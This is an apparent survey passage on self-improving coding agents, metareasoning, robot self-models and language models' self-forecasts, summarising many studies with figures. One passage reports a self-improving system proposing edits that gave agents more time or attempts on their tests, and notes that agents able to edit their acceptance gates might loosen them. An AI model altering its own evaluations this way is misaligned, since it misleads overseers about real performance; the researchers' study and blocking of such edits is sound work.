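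When two such agents play a game, each gets at least as much in the long run as it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. They may also settle on outcomes that ordinary game theory rules out, such as cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If both agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, every test yields 0.2, and a hypothesis that predicts 0.7 for defecting builds up a bad record. But other pairs of agents that meet the same requirements may settle on nearly any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself.

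### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Its agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the scaffold from changes to the model. The coding agents described here change only the scaffold.

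The search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scores and agents with few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a few programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

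Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared this search with two simpler ones, and both did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest version, so a bad change held back everything after it. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

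One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The method also assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks is better at improving itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption often fails. They judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Ideally, they would measure the expected performance of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. They estimate this from the share of all tests that members of the clade have passed so far.

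Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 4 of 20 each, so its clade has passed 20 of 60 tests, or 33%. Agent B solved 8 of 20, but its children solved 12 and 13, so its clade has passed 55%. A search guided by agents' own scores would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The machine chooses parents partly at random, so clades with few tests also get a chance. It also runs tests one at a time, so it need not use more of the budget on an agent that fails its first nine tasks.

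The clade estimate's correlation with later improvement was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used. In the main comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for another self-editing agent, SICA. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks, or about three points, which is less than the standard error of about six points for a score near 55% on 60 tasks. The difference in processor time is more striking, since the new search used less than half as much.

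Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that an agent that knew the true clade measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters and that tests are repeatable. It also assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, which the theory of the original Gödel machine does not assume. The result applies to the true measure, which depends on the best future descendant, while the program uses an average of past tests.

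### Better evidence and cheaper comparisons

Later systems kept the archive and changed other parts of the search. Earlier systems based each edit on one failed attempt at one task. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare the parent agent's attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare the parent's attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent.

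The new search reached 93.2% on a Polyglot subset, against 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, when both started from the same agent and had 200 tests each. On SWE-bench, the new search scored 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 73.3%. The new search's Polyglot result fell to 74.6% without the comparisons between lines of descent and to 79.7% without the comparisons between tasks. Liu and colleagues could repeat few of these searches because each takes 40 to 96 hours on eight high-end processors.

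*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reduces the cost of testing by having a separate language model, the judge, read the code of two agents and pick the one that looks better. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, so comparing a new agent with ten others costs 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6 and takes 2.6 hours of processor time. The search uses the judge's ranking to choose parent agents before their test results arrive. With o3-mini solving the tasks, the search reached 35.1% on Polyglot with the judge and 29.8% without it. The judge in that run was a stronger model than o3-mini, so the system relied on an outside model's judgment as well as on a model of itself.

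*SelfSearch* (2026) and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) go further and leave task scores out of the search. In *SelfSearch*, the agent learns from records of its earlier edits, on the hypothesis that editing its own code exercises skills that other tasks also need. The second paper examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without testing the changed agents on tasks. Such a search cannot build up a record in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense, because it never compares a promised reward with a measured one.

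### Forecasting an edit before running it

In October 2026, two groups published systems that forecast how an edit to an agent will change its test results. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to HyperAgents, an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit the part of itself that proposes edits. The forecaster is a program that prompts a fixed language model to predict how the edited agent would do on each task.

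Suppose the parent solves 60% of the tasks and the forecast for the changed agent is 65%, but past forecasts have been 10 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 55%, which is below the parent's score, so the agent sees the task-by-task forecast and may revise its edit once. The system then tests the new agent regardless of the forecast and stores the forecast with the result.

Every five rounds, the agent also rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions. The new version has to predict the results of the next five edits without seeing them. It replaces the old version only if its task forecasts are more accurate and its forecasts of the overall score are no less accurate after correcting for average bias.

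Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 rounds. They averaged the best score found so far over all rounds, which rewards early progress. On Polyglot, this average was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it, an improvement of 46%. The improvement fell to 10.9% when both methods had the same budget for language-model use, including forecasting. On 166 tasks that the search had not used, the final agents found with the forecaster scored 13.25 percentage points higher than the starting agent, compared with 5.42 points for those found without it.

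The forecasters improved with experience. In 19 of 28 comparisons, rewritten forecasters beat the version in use, and across four domains the final version's error was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first version's. A forecaster that had learned from paper reviewing and robot training also helped new agents learn to grade mathematics. On tasks outside the search, those agents were 4 points more accurate than agents that started with an untrained forecaster. The forecaster had therefore learned something about how edits work that applies to more than one agent.

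*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses a much simpler forecast, a weighted sum of the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. Each search first tests 96 edits to set the weights, which then stay fixed. In each of 24 later steps, it forecasts the results of eight proposed edits and tests only the most promising one.

The forecasts were weak predictors of measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But even a weak forecast helps when choosing among several edits. If forecasts and results were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the edit with the best forecast out of eight would be about 0.43 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.42 if the forecasts were perfect.

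Darzi and colleagues gave every method the same number of tests, including the tests used to set the weights. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, the forecasting search produced agents that solved 87.0% of held-out tasks. Forecasting from the parent's score alone led to 84.2%, a difference of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). A version of the Huxley-Gödel search reached 85.1%, and the interval for its difference from the forecasting search includes zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these two searches were almost equal, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

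These forecasts serve the same purpose as the estimates of a boundedly rational inductive agent, and Xie and colleagues' bias correction counteracts overestimation. Their system also tests every final edit and compares the result with the forecast. But when a forecast leads the agent to revise a draft, the system never tests that draft, so it cannot check the forecast. Darzi and colleagues' search never tests the seven edits it passes over. If its fixed weights undervalue a useful kind of edit, the search may never reveal the error, just as the agent that never left its island could not learn whether it would swim. Coverage rules out the lasting mistake of rejecting a higher promise without testing it. Neither system has a proof that its forecasts will become accurate.

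### Why scores from different papers do not form a ranking

Polyglot appears in most of these papers, but the models and tasks differ:

| Experiment | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel search | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | o3-mini | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues | o3-mini | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | – | 35.1% |
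| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 225 | 20.0% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60-task subset | 50.8% | – | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 145 | 22.0% | – | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 145 | 57.4% | – | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The Huxley-Gödel search scores from 25.7% to 77.9%, depending mostly on the model and the starting scaffold, so comparisons are safest within a row. Searches in the same row may still differ in other ways. In the second row, for example, the two searches used different models to write the edits.

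The scores give a lower bound on how far an agent falls short of the best program for its model. Zhang and colleagues' search showed that the starting scaffold fell at least 16.5 points short of what o3-mini could achieve on Polyglot. Fu and colleagues started from the same scaffold and model and raised that bound to 20.9 points. A better search could raise it again. For any score below 100%, the remaining room for improvement is unknown, because nobody knows what the best scaffold would achieve.

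### What a benchmark score leaves out

The best of many test scores is also likely to be a lucky one. If 20 agents can each solve 30% of all tasks and each attempts a random 50, the best of them will typically score about 42%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full set.

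The effect can be large enough to mislead a search. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Fu and colleagues' starting agent solved 29.2% of the full set. The agent with the highest search score solved 28.1%, so choosing by that score gained nothing. The agent that the judge chose had a slightly lower search score but solved 36.7% of the full set. The judge had found from the code that the other agent's main new feature was switched off by default.

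Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that changes itself can still rely on its test results. Their answer depends on the size of the family of predictors the agent could become. They measure that size by VC dimension, the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way.

In their example, an agent separates numbers into two classes with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers. If the labels came from coin flips, the agent could therefore reach a perfect score on 20 examples through a series of apparent improvements, and still be right only half the time on new ones.

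An agent that modifies itself keeps a guarantee of learning that holds for every distribution of examples exactly when the whole family of versions it can reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. A single fixed program has VC dimension 0 because it labels each example in only one way, but the set of all programs has infinite VC dimension.

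This matters for agents that can rewrite themselves in a general programming language. Limiting the code's length makes the family finite, but hardly helps in practice. Programs of 10,000 bytes can have a VC dimension of up to 80,000, while these searches test agents on 10 to a few hundred tasks.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule with two gates. The agent accepts a change only if the new version stays within a family whose size the designer fixed in advance, and if its error on separate validation examples falls by more than $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the real improvement that the designer wants from each change, and $\varepsilon$ allows for chance. It is roughly

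$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $K$ limits the VC dimension, $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the error has to fall by about 7 points plus $\tau$. With 60 examples it would have to fall by about 93 points, so the agent could accept almost nothing. These figures leave out constant factors.

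The coding agents' gains may still be real, because the theorem covers the worst possible distribution of examples, and real programming tasks have much in common. Tests on new kinds of tasks give more direct evidence, and their results are mixed. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Liu and colleagues took scaffolds developed on Polyglot and tested them on a harder software benchmark, where the starting agent scored 16.7%. Their own scaffold scored 26.7%, but the one from the Huxley-Gödel search scored only 13.3%.

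An agent could also raise its score by changing the test. Fu and colleagues saw their system propose edits that gave agents more time or more attempts, and they blocked all edits to the testing code. The two-gate rule has the same weakness, because an agent that can edit the gates may eventually benefit from loosening them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest either preventing the agent from editing the gates or requiring every change to them to pass another gate, which would then need protection too.

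## Deciding whether further thinking is worth its cost

Forecasting uses computing power that an agent could use for something else. Xie and colleagues' forecaster, for example, helped much less when the computing power it used came out of the same budget. An agent can waste less effort by using a model of its own deliberation to choose what to compute and when to stop, which researchers call metareasoning.

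The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose its computations based on the expected improvement in its move. J. E. Matheson independently had the same idea in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for choosing well after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game-playing programs on this principle in the late 1980s.

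### The value of a computation

Let $s$ stand for the results of everything the agent has computed so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected value of option $i$ given those results. If the agent will act right after one more computation, which costs $c$, the value of that computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c$$

where $s'$ includes the new result.

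Suppose the agent's best option is worth 0.70. A computation has a 10% chance of revealing an option worth 0.95 and otherwise changes nothing, but running it subtracts 0.02 from the value the agent gets. Its net value is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.70) − 0.02 = 0.005, so the agent should run it. If running it subtracted 0.03, the net value would be −0.005, and the agent should take the option worth 0.70 without running it.

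A computation has no value unless it might change the agent's choice. If the current favourite is worth more than 0.69 and a computation could only reveal options worth up to 0.69, the agent should skip it even if it would use almost no resources. Checking the favourite itself can still be worthwhile. Suppose the second-best option is worth 0.65, and a check has a 20% chance of showing that the favourite is worth only 0.45. The agent would then switch and gain 0.20, so the check is worth 0.04 on average, before subtracting the resources it uses.

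The 10% in the example is part of a self-model, like the solar controller's estimate of its chance of finding a better plan. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program that uses estimates of this kind to play Othello. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value, and makes its move when no computation has a positive net value. Its estimates come from statistics on how the score of a position compares with the score of the best position that can follow it. It ignores positions that could not change which move looks best.

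An improved version played against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead. Both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, which first appeared in 1990, gives these results:

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins (new program – alpha-beta) | Positions examined by the new program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
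|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 – 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 – 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Eight games are too few to show that the new program was stronger, since a player equal to its opponent would win at least six of them about 14% of the time. But the program was competitive while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. The table does not show how much time this saved, because the program also spent time calculating what each computation was worth.

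### The error of looking only one step ahead

The formula assumes that the agent will act after the next computation. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and show that it does not hold in general. An example from Hay and colleagues, with an invented cost, shows what can go wrong when it fails.

An agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or choose a risky option that gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. It considers the two probabilities equally likely. It can simulate the risky option, and each simulation succeeds with the option's true probability and reduces the agent's reward by 0.005.

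At first both options are worth 0.5. A successful simulation would raise the risky option's value by 0.056, to 0.556. A failed one would lower it to 0.444, and the agent would take the sure 0.5. The simulation is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.056 − 0.005, or about 0.023.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds. An agent that looks one step ahead then stops, because even a failure would only bring the risky option back to 0.5, level with the sure one. But two failures in a row would give it a reason to switch to the sure option. The best policy at this cost is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.032, compared with 0.023 for stopping after one.

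Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the single-step rule continues, the best policy does too. An agent that uses the rule may therefore stop too early but never too late.

The best policy has no fixed limit on the number of simulations, because successes and failures can keep cancelling out. In this example, the agent is still undecided after ten simulations about 1.7% of the time. But the average number of simulations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. Knowing the true probability would be worth 0.083 here, so the average is at most about 17.

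A better approximation, the "blinkered" rule, considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. In tests with 25 options, it had much lower regret than the single-step rule, even after Hay and colleagues counted the cost of the simulations. The single-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

They also tested a related rule in Go, against a program called UCT. UCT chose which moves to simulate with a method designed for slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so this method avoids weak-looking moves too much. It also has no rule for when to stop. The new program estimated the value of further simulations, stopped when that value was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move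 on a small board, it won 64% of its games against UCT.

Saving simulations matters because a computation can affect later decisions as well as the present one. The computation that cost 0.03 was not worth doing for an expected gain of 0.025. If the option it might reveal stayed available for ten similar decisions, the expected gain would be 0.25. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a learner incurs a cost to consider a new family of hypotheses and benefits for as long as the task lasts.

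### Performance profiles

Estimating the value of every small computation is laborious, so an agent can instead use a simpler self-model that gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of thinking time. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, call this a performance profile. They use it to control what they named anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return better ones the longer they run.

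Their example is a robot that has to recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Suppose two objects will reach the end in three seconds, and the robot's profiles give these chances of recognising them (the figures are invented):

| Seconds of thinking | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The robot should spend each second where it gains most. It should spend the first second on A, for a gain of 0.60, and the other two on B, for gains of 0.40 and 0.30. On average, it will then recognise 1.30 objects, compared with 0.85 if it spent all three seconds on B.

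This rule works when each extra second on an object adds less than the one before. Suppose one second on B gave only a 0.10 chance, while two seconds still gave 0.70. The robot would make the single-step error again, spending two seconds on A and one on B for a total of 0.85, when one on A and two on B would still give 1.30.

Profiles have other weaknesses. To compile a profile, programmers often need to solve more than a thousand problems, and they have to start again if they change the algorithm (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018, *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*). A profile is also an average, so it may not fit the problem at hand.

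They propose that the agent instead record the quality of its answer to the present problem about every tenth of a second, fit a curve to the record and extrapolate. They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, with 50 to 90 cities. The average loss of utility, counting both the quality of the route and the time taken, was as follows:

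| When the agent stops | With a curve from the present problem | With a profile from earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| When the next step is not worth its cost | 14% to 37% | 34% to 57% |
| When no later stopping point looks better | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1.8% to 3.7% |

The fitted curve did better than the profile, but looking further ahead made a much larger difference. Algorithms often go through periods with little or no improvement, and an agent that considers only the next step tends to give up during one.

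### The regress of deciding how to decide

The computation with a net value of 0.005 was worth doing only if the agent already knew the figures. If working out the 10% took time worth 0.006, the agent would end up 0.001 worse off than if it had acted without computing. Deciding whether to work out the 10% would also take time, and so would deciding whether to make that decision, a problem known as the infinite regress of metareasoning.

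Even one level of metareasoning can take a lot of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that dividing time among several anytime algorithms is NP-complete in general, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. Dividing effort among possible actions is at least as hard, even when evaluating each action is very simple. Dean and Boddy's scheduling rule is fast because it assumes diminishing returns, and their calculations leave out the time the rule itself takes.

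The regress also troubled economists. If people choose imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems inconsistent for a theory to assume that they choose the best method of choosing. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that a theory can consistently make this assumption.

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take $100 or a second payment, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not its result, so Lipman treats the second payment as uncertain. He then adds to the agent's options level by level:

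1. At the bottom are the two payments.
2. The next level adds procedures for choosing between them, such as testing the number on a computer and then deciding. The agent may not know how long the test would take.
3. The level after that adds ways to find this out, such as reading a book about algorithms. The agent may not know how useful the book is, and so on.

The regress settles if, at some level, the options already include every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options, because another level then adds nothing.

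All the finite levels together are enough if each procedure has a limited number of steps, and each computation has finitely many possible results and uses information from a limited number of levels. Any procedure then uses only finitely many levels, so it already appears at some finite level. Without such limits, a procedure could run a computation about the first level, then one about the second, and so on forever, in which case it would belong to none of the finite levels.

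Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it always stops changing at some level. This proof needs much weaker conditions: the number of levels one computation can draw on must have some bound, possibly infinite, and adding options must not change how the agent sees the old ones.

The economist builds these levels, and the agent does not have to think through them. Before it computes anything, the agent takes whichever option looks best, which may be a long procedure. The regress therefore ends in a judgement made without further thought, which may be badly wrong. Lipman's theorem supports a way of modelling people, but a programmer could not build an agent from it. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, and his proof does not show how to construct the final set of options. He also notes that no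 procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

In practice, someone or something outside the agent's current deliberation has to set the top level. Russell and Subramanian object to Good's ideal because choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Under bounded optimality, the designer instead searches for the best program, and does so only once. If finding a good stopping rule uses up 100 units of value and the rule adds 0.005 units to each of a million decisions, it adds 5,000 units in total.

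An agent can also learn a rule for when to stop thinking. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) treat thinking as a decision problem in which each computation reduces the total reward and stopping earns the reward of the resulting choice. Their program learned nearly optimal policies for deciding when to stop, how to divide computation among options and how to plan. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after they counted the time spent on metareasoning. A learned rule can fail if the agent's later problems differ from those it learned on, and the agent might not notice.

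### Language models that learn when to stop

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, then a special token that ends the reasoning, then an answer. They often keep reasoning long after they have found their answer. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B reached a correct answer early and kept it in 87.8% of its attempts at MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In half of those attempts, it reached that answer within the first 21% of the text it wrote.

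Brown and colleagues trained the model to stop sooner:

1. They recorded 1,000 complete attempts at 50 problems.
2. They cut each attempt off at up to 40 points and had the model give a short answer from each.
3. They labelled a point "stop" if the answer there and at every later point agreed with the final one, and "continue" otherwise.
4. They trained the model to produce the token that ends its reasoning at the "stop" points, while keeping its other predictions close to the original ones.

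The "stop" label requires all the later answers to agree because a model can reach the correct answer and then abandon it. In one attempt at a pie chart problem, the model had the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens, but then changed it to 106. It returned to 107 and kept that answer from token 1,573 onward, so the "stop" labels begin there.

A wrong answer also gets the label "stop" if the model never corrects it. This fits the theory, since further thinking that does not change the answer has no value.

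On MATH-500, the trained model used 40% fewer tokens (2,904 instead of 4,829), and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, token use fell by 39% and accuracy by 0.2 points. Brown and colleagues got a much worse result with a fixed limit. When they cut the original Qwen3-4B off at 4,096 tokens, it used 3,115 on average and scored 87.7%.

They also compared Settle with other ways of stopping the same model:

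| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | What determines when the model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,829 | Its ordinary training |
| Settle | 94.4% | 2,904 | Training on whether its answers change |
| DEER | 94.8% | 3,153 | Its confidence in trial answers |
| Halt Vector | 93.8% | 4,165 | A change to its weights that encourages stopping |
| Separate controller | 90.5% | 4,038 | A small network trained on the same labels |
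| Imitation | 87.5% | 2,345 | Examples cut off at the first stable answer |

In these accuracy figures, an answer counts as wrong if the model reaches its limit of 16,384 tokens before finishing. Settle therefore scores higher than the original model, although it is slightly less accurate when both have to answer at the limit. DEER was a little more accurate than Settle but used 9% more tokens, partly because it has to write the trial answers.

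### Whether the stopping rule is a self-model

Settle's stopping rule reflects some knowledge of the model's own behaviour. At the same point in the reasoning, the trained model's probability of stopping helps predict whether a correct answer will stay correct, while the original model's probability is hardly better than chance.

However, the rule does not estimate the gain from further thinking or compare it with a cost. The balance between accuracy and tokens depends on a weight that Brown and colleagues set during training. When they raised it from 0.10 to 0.25, the model used 2,356 tokens and scored 93.7%. If the price of computing changed, the designer would have to retrain the model to change the balance.

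*DeepJEPA* (2026) makes the comparison explicit in a world model, which predicts the results of actions for a planner. The system can refine each prediction up to four times. One component forecasts how much the next refinement would improve the prediction, and the system continues only if the forecast improvement is above a threshold. This forecast is an explicit self-model. It covers only the next refinement, which works well if each refinement helps less than the one before.

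Other systems use a separate component to decide whether to keep thinking. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes excessive reasoning as a failure to weigh the expected benefit of more thinking against the resources it uses, and adds a controller that makes this judgement during reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that reasons explicitly about what work to do next. With three leading models on four benchmarks, this agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so better metareasoning does not always reduce the amount of thinking.

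A full calculation of the value of computation would also account for the stakes. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points on each of two exam questions, one worth ten points and the other worth one. The tokens would add half a point to the expected score on the first question and a twentieth of a point on the second. But *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found that reasoning models fail to ration their computing across questions. Work cited in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* found that when several questions share a token budget, the models respond only weakly to each question's point value. Settle's training would not correct this, because its labels depend only on whether the answer changes.

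## How accurate and useful self-models are in built systems

A language model that allocates its tokens badly may forecast the benefit of further thinking poorly, or forecast it well but not use the forecast. Accuracy and use therefore need separate measurements, and neither guarantees better performance. A solar controller that forecasts each day's output to within 1% gains nothing from that accuracy if it picks its plan by a fixed rule. A controller whose forecasts are all 20% too high can still pick the best of several plans.

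### Robots that model their own bodies

An industrial robot normally comes with a fixed model of its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that kept modelling itself. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) describes its self-model as a physics simulator with copies of the robot's limbs, motors, sensors and environment. The model was good enough to produce a walking gait, but the designers had to supply the simulator, including the laws of mechanics.

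Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, had robots learn the whole model from data:

1. The robot moves at random and records its joint positions, speeds and tilt.
2. A model learns to predict the robot's next state from its present state and motor commands.
3. A reinforcement learner practises a task inside the model, which supplies each new state in place of the real body. The designers supply the reward, such as forward speed for walking.
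4. The robot carries out the policy that the learner found.

The model contains nothing about the task, so a simulated robot that had learned to walk could also learn to jump without collecting new data.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used six simulated robots to compare this method with a reinforcement learner trained directly on the same amount of data. The benefit of the self-model grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways its body can move. With 1,000 recorded states, a straight-line fit accounted for 90% of the variation in benefit (R² = 0.90). But six robots is a small sample, and if each counts as one data point, a 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.36 to 0.99.

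On a real robot with 12 degrees of freedom, the self-model improved performance by 3,000%. The robot walked forward when trained with a self-model but never managed to without one. That difference is more informative than the percentage, which is large because the baseline was close to zero.

These robots' self-models helped them find policies, but the success of the policies is only indirect evidence that the models were accurate. Schulze and Lipson (2023) measured accuracy directly in *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning*. Their robot had seven degrees of freedom and learned the shape of its body in different poses from ordinary images labelled with the camera's position and the joint settings. By a standard measure of distance between shapes, the model's error was 2% of the size of the robot's workspace. They then used the model to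 plan movements.

A system can also be easy to predict without having a self-model. Kwon and Choe, in *Internal State Predictability as an Evolutionary Precursor of Self-Awareness and Agency*, evolved about 130 small neural networks that balanced a pole on a moving cart. They trained separate networks to predict the activity of each controller's three internal neurons. The ten most predictable controllers coped better with a steeper starting tilt than the ten least predictable, although all had done well in training. Because the controllers never received the predictions, the experiment suggests that predictable controllers can be more robust but doesn't test whether they benefit from predicting themselves.

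### Environments that simulate the agent

A body model predicts what follows from a motor command. It does not help when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in some other situation, as with the employer who reads a job applicant's source code. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents tests for such cases, using extended environments that receive the agent as an input and can run copies of it.

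In one of these environments, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent's reward is +1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent to see whether it would press a button if there were one, and the reward is −1 if it would and +1 if it would not. An agent that presses every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, and one that never presses averages +0.5.

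Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. Such an algorithm links each reward to the observation and action that preceded it, and in a room with a button, pressing it always brings a reward. The penalty comes in other rooms, where nothing the agent does can prevent it. To find the better policy, the agent would have to connect the penalty with what it would do in a room with a button.

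Standard algorithms do well, however, in a repeated version of Newcomb's paradox. The agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with $1,000. The environment has put $1 million in the opaque box only if a copy of the agent would take that box alone. The algorithms quickly learn to take only the opaque box. They can learn this without a self-model because the reward immediately follows each choice. A good result in one extended environment is therefore weak evidence of self-reflection.

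Alexander and colleagues averaged scores over 25 environments and over the same environments with all rewards reversed, so an agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0. They also tested a modification called a reality check, in which the agent searches its history for any action it would not have taken and, if it finds one, repeats its first action from then on. A real history never contains such an action, so the check changes only what simulated copies do.

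| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The check helps, for example, in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero. A learner's choices depend on its rewards, so the altered history soon contains an action that the learner would not have taken. The simulated copy then repeats its first action forever, and the environment rewards the agent for taking that action, which is easy to learn. The check raises the score by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour trivial, not by teaching the agent what that behaviour is.

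The simple rule takes the first action that has never led to punishment after the same observation. It has no self-model, yet it scores highest. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their environments and warn against using the scores to rank the learning algorithms.

In a later version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues define an ideal score by replacing the environments in the Legg–Hutter measure with extended ones. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment can score differently, because they may behave differently in situations that neither would ever enter. The score, like the original measure, depends on the choice of universal computer. The researchers also combined two extended environments with a standard pole-balancing task, and the reality check improved both algorithms they tried.

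### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Researchers judge a model's forecasts of its own success on calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. They discriminate well if tasks the model solves get higher forecasts than tasks it fails. The usual score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that solves 35% of tasks and always forecasts 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts cannot help it choose which tasks to attempt.

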